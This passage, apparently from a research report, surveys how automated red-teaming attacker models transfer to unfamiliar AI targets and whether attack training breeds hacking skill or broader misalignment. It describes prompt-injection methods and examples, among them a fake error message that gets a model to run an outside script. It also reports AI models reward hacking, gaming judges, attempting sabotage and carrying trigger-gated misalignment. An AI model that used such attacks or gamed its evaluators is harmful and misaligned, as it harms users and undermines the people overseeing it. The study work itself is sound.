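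Copied attacks vary widely in how often they succeed, however. When the team used one goal across 16 banking tasks, AutoInject's text succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1.7% of the time. In the test where it succeeded 55.8% of the time, Gemini finished the user's own task only 6.7% of the time, down from 50% without an attack, so many users would have noticed that something was wrong.

Inputs that work against a stronger model may be more likely to work against other models. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 117 harmless-looking instructions that had led agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5 to do something unsafe while operating a computer, and tested them on other agents. EvoCUA-32B and EvoCUA-8B resisted better than the closed agents in the test but still failed on 35.0% and 37.6% of the instructions, respectively. Instructions that had worked on Opus, the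 stronger model, transferred better than those that had worked on Haiku.

### Unfamiliar goals

An attacker can also fail because the goal is new, even if it has trained against the target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described to it in words. They started with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that still had its ordinary safety training.

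The goals came from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. Most training goals were to get the target to produce offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-out goals mainly involved code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The team combined the examples with the disguises to produce 36,220 different sets of instructions for training the attacker. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed attack 0, and output with no usable attack −0.2. A judge model used the questions to decide which attacks had succeeded, so the team didn't need a specialised detector for each training goal. For the held-out goals, the team measured success with garak's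 own detectors, which weren't used in training.

The attacker the team selected as its best succeeded 85% of the time on familiar goals, up from 34% before training. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. The untrained model received the same detailed instructions, so these gains came from the training.

The selected attacker had trained against Gemma-3-12B. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached a 38% success rate on the held-out goals. The team had chosen between versions by their success on familiar goals, which evidently doesn't reliably predict success on new ones. For some held-out goals, success peaked partway through training, a sign that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

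The team tested the attackers against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On familiar goals, attackers trained against a different model transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B. This pattern did not appear on the held-out goals.

The held-out results are approximate. On some goals, the trained and untrained attackers both scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal into something the detector didn't test for. The malware detector only checks whether the reply contains code, so it counts harmless code as a success and misses code in some programming languages.

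Training on many goals may have kept attackers from learning shortcuts to the reward. In earlier experiments, the team trained each attacker on one goal, with a garak detector supplying the reward. The attacker trained on the malware goal learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, because any code earned the reward. The team found few such shortcuts after it switched to many goals and the yes-or-no questions, but it made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

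### A small attacker against unfamiliar agents

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) studied transfer in a setting where one AI agent talks to another. The target, called the Operator, can use tools such as a bank account or an inbox on someone's behalf. The attacker, Slingshot, has no tools. It can only send messages, as another agent might when arranging a meeting, to try to get the Operator to do something it would normally refuse. The files and emails the Operator reads contain no hidden instructions.

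A program checks whether the Operator carried out the forbidden action, so the measured success rate doesn't depend on a judge model. A judge model did influence training by giving partial credit for coherent attacks and penalising refusals.

Slingshot is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that trained against the 32-billion-parameter version. Training took 39 hours on four A100 chips. Nellessen and Kachman tested it on 41 tasks held out of training, chosen because the untrained attacker almost always failed at them. Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model given written instructions on how to attack.

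The table gives success rates on the same tasks for the training target and some other models. In the "simple request" column, the untrained model received the goal but no advice on how to attack.

| Target | Untrained, simple request | Untrained, told how to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
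| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot trained against a small open model and then had a 56.0% success rate against Gemini, a commercial model. Attack training added only about 15 points, because Gemini had already complied with 40.7% of the simple requests. The gain against DeepSeek was about twice as large.

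Against the last three models in the table, Slingshot did worse than the untrained model given attack instructions. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts and 62% of the untrained model's. This is probably because Slingshot had learned essentially one approach, sending a short message phrased as a series of strict commands. That worked on models that tend to obey commands, but it seems to have made other models more likely to refuse than an ordinary request would.

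Nellessen and Kachman suggest that models share weaknesses when their developers use similar safety data and methods. This is plausible, but they can't check it without the closed models' training data. Similar safety training also doesn't easily explain why Slingshot did much better against Gemini and DeepSeek than against the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is closely related to the model it trained against.

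They also point out that Slingshot did better against Meta-SecAlign-8B than against its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest that training Meta-SecAlign against prompt injection had weakened its other defences. The untrained attacker's results support this, since simple requests worked 20.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 0.4% of the time against Llama. The model seems to have become easier for anyone to misuse through conversation. However, the test didn't use the separate channel for untrusted text that Meta-SecAlign's defence relies on.

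### Harder training targets

Slingshot trained against a single model that wasn't especially robust. In September 2026, a team at Penn State and Purdue got much broader transfer from an even smaller attacker, with 4 billion parameters. This attacker specialised in indirect prompt injection and trained against a series of increasingly robust models (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Climbing the Hill*).

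Training directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra did not work, because every attack failed. Training on a weaker target first helped only if the next target was not too much harder. An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini and then on Luna succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 1.4% of test cases, compared with 87.5% for one that started on GPT-5-nano instead.

The team therefore checks before each stage that the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next target. An attacker trained against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 45.0% of cases, compared with 1.6% for an attacker that skipped Luna.

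Yin and colleagues then tried this attacker on six models it had not trained against, again allowing ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 95.4% of cases against DeepSeek V4 Flash, 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna, 35.5% against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and about 22% against both GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It succeeded in 87.1% of cases against the sixth, a Qwen model with a defence designed for adaptive injection attacks. Before training, the attacker had succeeded in 0.2% of cases against Muse Spark and in none against the other five.

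This is stronger evidence of transfer than Slingshot's results, because the untrained attacker almost always failed against these targets. But the tests did not include the flagship models with the best published results, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

The attacker also did better on the kind of task it had trained on, at least against stronger targets. All its training tasks involved GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Against GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded in 80% of GitHub cases, 47% of daily-life cases and 15% of shopping cases. Against DeepSeek, it succeeded in at least 94% of cases in each category.

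In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded only about 3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, but the 4-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 69.6% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. These higher rates don't show that it is a better attacker than GPT-Red, because the tasks were different and it had trained against both models. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and it seems to be much less robust against attacks unlike them.

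Varied training targets also seem to help, as OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments suggested.

### Learning from the new target

Slingshot and the Penn State attacker both wrote their attacks for new models without seeing any replies. An attacker that can read replies can also succeed by learning what is different about its target. This probably helped AdvGRPO's multi-message attackers succeed against three models they had not trained on. GPT-Red also does better when it can query its target.

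An attacker with enough general ability may not need attack training. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which reasoning models received written instructions to jailbreak other models, then planned and carried out the attacks without further help. The overall success rate was 97.14%. The attacking models had not practised on their targets, so their success came from general ability and what they learned during the attack.

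Further training against the new target can help even more. When Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

Much of this improvement carried over to the next version of the target. Meta had described Muse Spark 1.3 as more resistant to prompt injection, and the original attacker succeeded in only 22.0% of cases against it. The attacker with extra training on version 1.2 succeeded in 73.9%, although it had never trained on 1.3. An updated model may still be vulnerable to an attacker trained on its predecessor.

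However, the design of the system around a model can stop attacks from transferring. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, so the injected instruction didn't lead directly to an action. Chen and colleagues also describe systems that fix the agent's sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection then cannot add an action, whatever its wording, but the agent becomes less flexible.

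### Why transfer helps both testers and intruders

An attacker that transfers well lets a developer test a new model without first training another attacker. It also lets an outside tester examine a product without knowing which model the product uses. Even a low success rate can be useful, because further training can build on the attacks that succeed.

Intruders benefit for the same reasons. Nellessen and Kachman point out that an intruder could train an attacking model entirely on local hardware, against open-weight models, before sending anything to a commercial service. The service's provider would never see the practice attempts, so it couldn't respond to them by blocking the intruder's account.

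An attacker that transfers well also fails fewer times once the real attack begins. On the tasks it could solve, Slingshot needed an average of 1.3 attempts against its training target, while the untrained attacker with instructions needed 52.3. A provider that watches for repeated refusals would have a much better chance of catching the untrained attacker. Slingshot loses some of this advantage on unfamiliar models, needing 2.0 attempts against DeepSeek, 6.4 against Gemini and 23.0 against Llama 3.1 8B.

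Poor transfer is a bigger problem for a tester than for an intruder. An intruder whose attacks fail on one product can try another, but a tester may wrongly conclude that the product is safe. Slingshot's failure against Claude 3 Haiku, for example, is weak evidence of how an attacker trained against Haiku would do. A developer can test this by continuing to train the attacker against its own model, which it can query as often as it likes.

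## Does attack training spread into wider offensive skill or bad character?

An attacker that can break an unfamiliar chatbot may also have become better at breaking into ordinary software or manipulating people. It may also have become deceptive toward its own users. These are separate worries because a skilled attacker could still behave well whenever nobody has asked it to attack, as a professional security tester does, and a malicious model could be bad at attacking.

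### What attacking a model has in common with hacking and manipulation

Attacking an AI agent and breaking into a computer both involve trying something, studying the response and trying again. GPT-Red does this with its query tool, much as a person does when looking for a flaw in a web server.

Persistence helps with both attacking AI models and hacking software. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns per task and 11.5% in a similar test where it ran into fewer limits. A model that had learned to keep going and use its turns well could therefore get better at hacking without learning anything new about software.

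Some of GPT-Red's attacks also use knowledge of how programmers work. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red planted a fake error message in a coding project. The message said the project's standard check was out of date and needed a script from an outside address, and GPT-5.5 made the change. A criminal might try the same thing on a human programmer.

The overlap with manipulating people is less consistent. GPT-Red posed as an administrator with the vending machine, as human fraudsters have long done with their victims. Another of its attacks reached a person indirectly by getting GPT-5.4 to tell a user that some traders turn off two-step verification to log in faster. But few people would mistake a fake chain of thought for their own reasoning. Slingshot's strict commands worked poorly on several models and would presumably put off most people too. An attacker could therefore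 become much better at fooling models while learning little that works on people.

### Why attack training might add little

The starting model may already have most of the relevant skills. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, which could turn about a quarter of the known software flaws in one benchmark into working exploits. GPT-5.5 also did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier data-theft scenarios. If GPT-Red is good at hacking, much of that ability might come from GPT-5.5 rather than from attack training.

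Attack training also spreads less than one might expect, even among attacks on chatbots. NVIDIA's attacker model improved far less on goals left out of its training than on those included, and breaking into a web server is even less like what it was trained to do.

A developer could find out whether attack training spreads into wider offensive skill by giving the attacker and its starting model the same hacking and persuasion tests. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-Red. Their evaluations measure how well it attacks AI systems.

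The starting model in this comparison should be a version without refusals. If it refuses to hack and the attacker doesn't, the attacker will look more skilled even if it has learned nothing. The test would also need many tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. If Sol were the starting model, an attacker trained from it would have to solve about 51 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, treating the two results as independent. A test of this size could therefore easily miss a gain smaller than 7.5 percentage points.

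Persuasion would be harder to measure. Using a language model as the target would cost less than recruiting people, but the model might fall for tricks that no person would, and the test needs to distinguish those tricks from ones that work on people.

### What specialised cyber models suggest

The closest available comparison is between OpenAI's general models and the versions it trains further for hacking, which it offers to approved security researchers for finding and fixing flaws. If direct training in hacking adds only a little hacking skill, training in prompt injection should usually add less, because it is less closely related to hacking.

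The clearest figures come from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a known flaw and must write a working exploit, meaning a program that uses the flaw to run code without permission. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports the scores for GPT-5.5 and its cyber version. The GPT-6 Astra announcement reports scores for the later general models, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports scores for the later cyber models.

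| General model | Its score | Score of its cyber version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 |

The top row isn't comparable with the other two because OpenAI had rebuilt the test by August 2026. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on the rebuilt test, beating GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had scored 39.5% on the original. The gains in the lower rows are approximate because OpenAI may have tested the cyber models under different conditions from Sol and Astra. It removed a six-hour time limit for Sol and Astra, though it says the limit makes little difference.

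#### General progress against specialisation

Specialising GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by less than 2 points. The next general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 12 points higher than Sol and about 10 points higher than the specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, another general model, scored 30.4% on OpenAI's version of the test, close to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Astra also did much better than Sol, the other general model, on other tests. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen older flaws in training, so it built a test from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0%, far above either of Sol's scores. On Irregular's challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, though neither solved any in the hardest group.

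The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar jump on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because of a setup error, the two Astra models started further inside the network than the researchers intended, so the result is better evidence of what they can do after getting in than of whether they could get in.

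OpenAI's ordinary training may well include many security tasks, and some of the progress in its general models could come from those. Even so, an attacker model's hacking ability probably depends more on its starting model than on anything it learns from attacking chatbots. An attacker built on GPT-6 Astra would be a more capable hacker than one built on GPT-5.6 Sol even if attack training added nothing to either.

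#### How far the cyber training itself spread

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol, was better than Sol at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity, but did worse on a broader test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

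The cyber model also did worse than Sol on ExploitBench, a harder benchmark related to ExploitGym that leaves more of the software's defences on and gives the agent less information. Sol's lead narrowed when the limit for each model rose from 300 turns to 600. OpenAI says the cyber model improved only on some specialised tasks that it was directly trained for.

This is probably the best evidence against a large spillover from attack training. If practice at writing exploits doesn't reliably help on a similar exploit-writing test, practice at writing emails to deceive AI agents seems unlikely to help much.

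The argument isn't conclusive, because the amount of training matters too. GPT-Red's training run was exceptionally large, and the cyber models may have had much less training. A very large amount of loosely related practice could do more than a small amount of direct practice. Specialisation also seems to have worked better on the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, including those Astra didn't refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a test of finding website flaws, the cyber version found 40.3% and Astra 32%.

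#### Willingness can matter more than skill

The cyber models differ most from their general counterparts in which requests they comply with. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while Sol completed 1.5%. With its outer safeguards removed, as OpenAI does for approved defenders, Sol still completed only 2.0%, so nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself.

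The same difference can make a benchmark misleading. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra completed none because it refused them all. A reader who took that result as a measure of skill would greatly overestimate how much specialisation had added.

Comparisons between model generations are even harder to interpret. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 of 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same testing system. The newer model is a generation ahead, is a specialist, and may have refused less often, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

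Attack training probably also makes a model more willing to attack, since it often penalises the model for holding back. The trained model could therefore be more useful to a hacker even if it is no better at hacking than the original.

Willingness doesn't always spread either. GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained specifically for security work, yet it completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing. A model that readily writes prompt injections may still refuse to write an exploit. Developers can easily test willingness and should do so separately from skill, because a model that starts complying can be dangerous immediately, while a small gain in skill may make no practical difference.

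### How narrow training can change a model's character

The worry about character comes from a 2025 discovery called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task starts to behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them.

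The examples contained nothing about violence or power, but when the team asked the model unrelated questions, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code gave no such answers.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of about 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

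Attack training could plausibly cause the same problem. If training a model to supply faulty code can change how it answers questions about its wishes, training it on thousands of rounds of simulated fraud might do so too.

#### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate the kind of character who would give them, even when it answers other questions.

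To test this, the team compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Several features connected with bad characters became more active, and one, which they called a "toxic persona", had the most influence. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

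The team also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training, which matters for attackers. More encouragingly, fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Correcting a model through its features is less practical. Schreiber and Goldstein note that this requires full access to the model and an autoencoder trained for that model. They also note that Wang and colleagues did not test whether the corrected model could still do its narrow task. A developer who wants an honest but effective attacker would need to know whether it could.

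The persona account predicts that the effects of attack training depend on which character the training examples suggest. Very different people, such as a con artist and a professional security tester, may write exactly the same fake email.

### Which models are affected, and when

To find out how common emergent misalignment is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained two copies of each of 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters, one on 5,400 examples of insecure code and the other on secure code. They then had each copy complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each. The sentences covered eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking.

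One opening prompts the model to say what the speaker would do after someone betrayed their trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how well aligned each completion was, from 0 to 10. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so the team compared the insecure copy's score with the other copy's. They ran the experiment twice with different random seeds.

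Only two of the 12 models showed a significant gap in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. Three models showed a significant gap in one run, and the other seven showed none in either. The team also repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect. It was strongest on a test of deception, where misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points.

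Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap. Most published academic attackers have 14 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them much smaller than the two models that were consistently affected. GPT-Red started as one of the most capable models of its time, so these results are less reassuring about it.

Small size is not reliable protection, though, because the content of the training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on insecure code had no effect on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, but training on harmful medical advice left it misaligned about 42% of the time. It is hard to guess whether training on deceptive messages to other AI systems would be closer to the code or to the medical advice.

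#### Stopping early

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is named for when misalignment appears during training. The team saved copies of each model throughout its 40 or so training steps and measured their alignment and their skill at writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 with no significant sign of misalignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply while its skill barely improved.

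The other affected models followed a similar pattern. Across the seven runs with a significant gap, the last copy saved before the gap appeared had learned 93% of the skill on average. Five of those copies had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so for that model the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Training at 3% of the usual rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

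Early stopping may sometimes hide misalignment without preventing it. On hostile prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained version. The scores are somewhat noisy, since Haiku and a second judge model agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions.

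It isn't obvious how to apply this to attackers. Stopping early would have a drawback, because GPT-Red's precursors found their most elaborate attacks late in training. Self-play may avoid the problem, since the misalignment appeared after the models had almost nothing left to learn about their task, and an attacker that faces an improving defender always has more to learn. An attacker that keeps training against a fixed target it already beats nearly every time is more like the overtrained models. This reasoning extrapolates from fine-tuning on fixed examples, and reinforcement learning could have different effects.

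### Does it matter that the attacker is authorised?

In the insecure-code experiments, the assistant betrays a user who trusts it by giving them insecure code without saying so. But a model in training as an attacker does what its developer asked, and it deceives only a test system. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that the betrayal matters. They think GPT-4o did worst on the deception test because supplying insecure code without telling the user is more like deception than like other kinds of misbehaviour.

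Betley and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the insecure code but changing the users' messages to request it for a computer security class. This prevented the emergent misalignment. We would expect this result if the persona account is right, because the model learned to write the same faulty code but the request gave an innocent reason for it.

Later researchers turned the idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues used this method to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

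The closest test to attack training is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became more broadly misaligned, even attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

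These results are a good reason to tell an attacker model, truthfully, that it is doing authorised testing. None of the experiments trained a model to attack other AI systems, but they cover both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the explanation for the bad behaviour made a large difference in all of them.

#### What authorisation doesn't cover

An attacker is allowed to fool its target but not the judge that scores its attacks. Attackers often learn to fool both, as when models related to GPT-Red earned rewards by exploiting badly written rules. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training models to game their tests produced emergent misalignment, even though the content was harmless. Exploiting a flawed judge could therefore teach an attacker bad habits even if the attacks themselves don't harm its character. This gives developers a second reason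 to fix an unreliable judge, besides getting accurate success rates.

The bad behaviour can also stay hidden until a particular prompt triggers it. Schreiber and Goldstein report that targeted prompts can bring back much of the behaviour that inoculation prompting suppresses. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and it was misaligned only when the phrase appeared. An attacker model trained with a notice of authorisation might similarly learn to deceive whenever it sees such a notice, which anyone with access to the model could write.

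#### Evidence from models trained to attack

Some models have learned to attack without obvious damage to their behaviour. In Self-RedTeam, a single model learned both to attack and to defend, and it became safer as a defender. However, its training also rewarded safe replies, and all its versions were small.

GPT-6 Cyber is better evidence about large models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and in one test it left an off-limits service alone 99.93% of the time. A model can evidently learn both offensive skill and restraint when its developer trains for both. OpenAI also mixed ordinary tasks, including some for honesty, into GPT-Red's training. These tasks resemble the harmless examples that restored good behaviour in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

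An attacker trained to win without such a counterweight is a different case, and success at staying in scope doesn't measure honesty or attitudes towards people. A developer could test for changes in both with something like Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence test, which needs only 720 completions per model. The developer could run it on the starting model and on copies saved during attack training, with and without the notice of authorisation. This would show whether the attacker's character was changing and whether the notice was only concealing the change.

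## Can an attacker be built that can do little else?

If an attacker could do little besides attack, developers would have less reason to worry about its other skills. An attacker can be limited in its knowledge, in the actions it can take, or in the time, computing power and queries it gets. One that is limited in one way may not be limited in the others. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so it has broad knowledge, but its harness restricts where it can place an attack and how often it can query the target. The Go-playing attackers described below have knowledge limited to Go, but one of them trained for the equivalent of six years on a single graphics chip.

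### Attackers with no language

The clearest narrow attackers come from games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers for contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The attacker played the blocker against a runner that had learned by self-play. An ordinary blocker beat this runner 47% of the time, while the attacker beat it 86% of the time. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner failed to get past.

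To find out why, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner. The ordinary blocker did better, winning 78% of games, but the runner won 99% against the attacker. The attacker had learned which postures would disrupt this particular runner when the runner saw them, not how to block. The postures had to be specific, since lying still or moving at random worked less than 1% of the time.

The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the target's training. Its method depended on the game's rules. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Two other targets coped better, and ordinary opponents did better against them than the attacker did.

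#### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did the same to KataGo, the strongest public Go program. Their attacker started as a random network and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It could also query KataGo's network to predict the program's replies.

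The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team added a rule that prevented this and trained another attacker, which found the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

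The Go attacker's skill can't transfer to hacking or fraud. It takes in a Go board and outputs a move, so it has no way to write an email or run a program. It also started with no knowledge of anything else, so it has no other abilities for further training to bring out. Making it do another job would essentially mean building a new system. Even within Go, its skill barely transferred to other programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

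A narrow attacker can produce a finding that people can use widely. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

#### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from cyclic positions, which stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this version of KataGo and against one they had hardened themselves through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table shows the new attackers' results. "Search" is the number of search steps KataGo took before each move, and Tseng and colleagues consider the program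 superhuman above 64.

| Version of KataGo | New attacker's method | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

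In the new "gift" attack, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition then stop KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack to the training too, but another cyclic attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at the highest search setting in the table. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

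*Beyond the Board* (2024), the project's own summary, reports that the defences did increase the computing power needed to attack KataGo, mostly at high search settings. At lower settings, a new attacker learned to beat the defended version sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one.

These results are good evidence that a narrow attacker can be useful. KataGo had been public for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

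#### Bad drivers for self-driving cars

Researchers have also used narrow attackers outside games. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest cars. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each car: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

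Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes are so rare. After the team discarded the 99.3% of steps in which a crash was not a realistic possibility and trained on the rest, the network learned to cause crashes.

A tester also wants to know how often the car would crash in normal traffic. For this, the team trained the simulated cars to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at selected moments, with a known probability. Each crash then counts with a weight of

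P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that sequence of events in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 normal drives, but once in ten test drives. Each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In a simulated two-lane highway test, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched that of ordinary simulation, and reaching the required precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The same simulated cars also worked on a second self-driving system without retraining. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that the team then used the method on physical test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones.

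GPT-Red's success rates can't be converted into real-world risks in this way, because that would require knowing how often real attackers write each possible injection. But traffic attackers can reveal only failures that other cars can cause, so they can't show whether the car being tested recognises a fallen tree.

### Narrowing an attacker that uses language

An attack on a chatbot or an agent is usually text, and almost any text might work. A developer who wants a language model that can do little except attack therefore has to limit what the model can write or what it knows.

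#### Starting from a small model

A small model knows less than a large one and is worse at long tasks, so it has less skill to misuse. But it will probably miss failures in strong targets. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success rates fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

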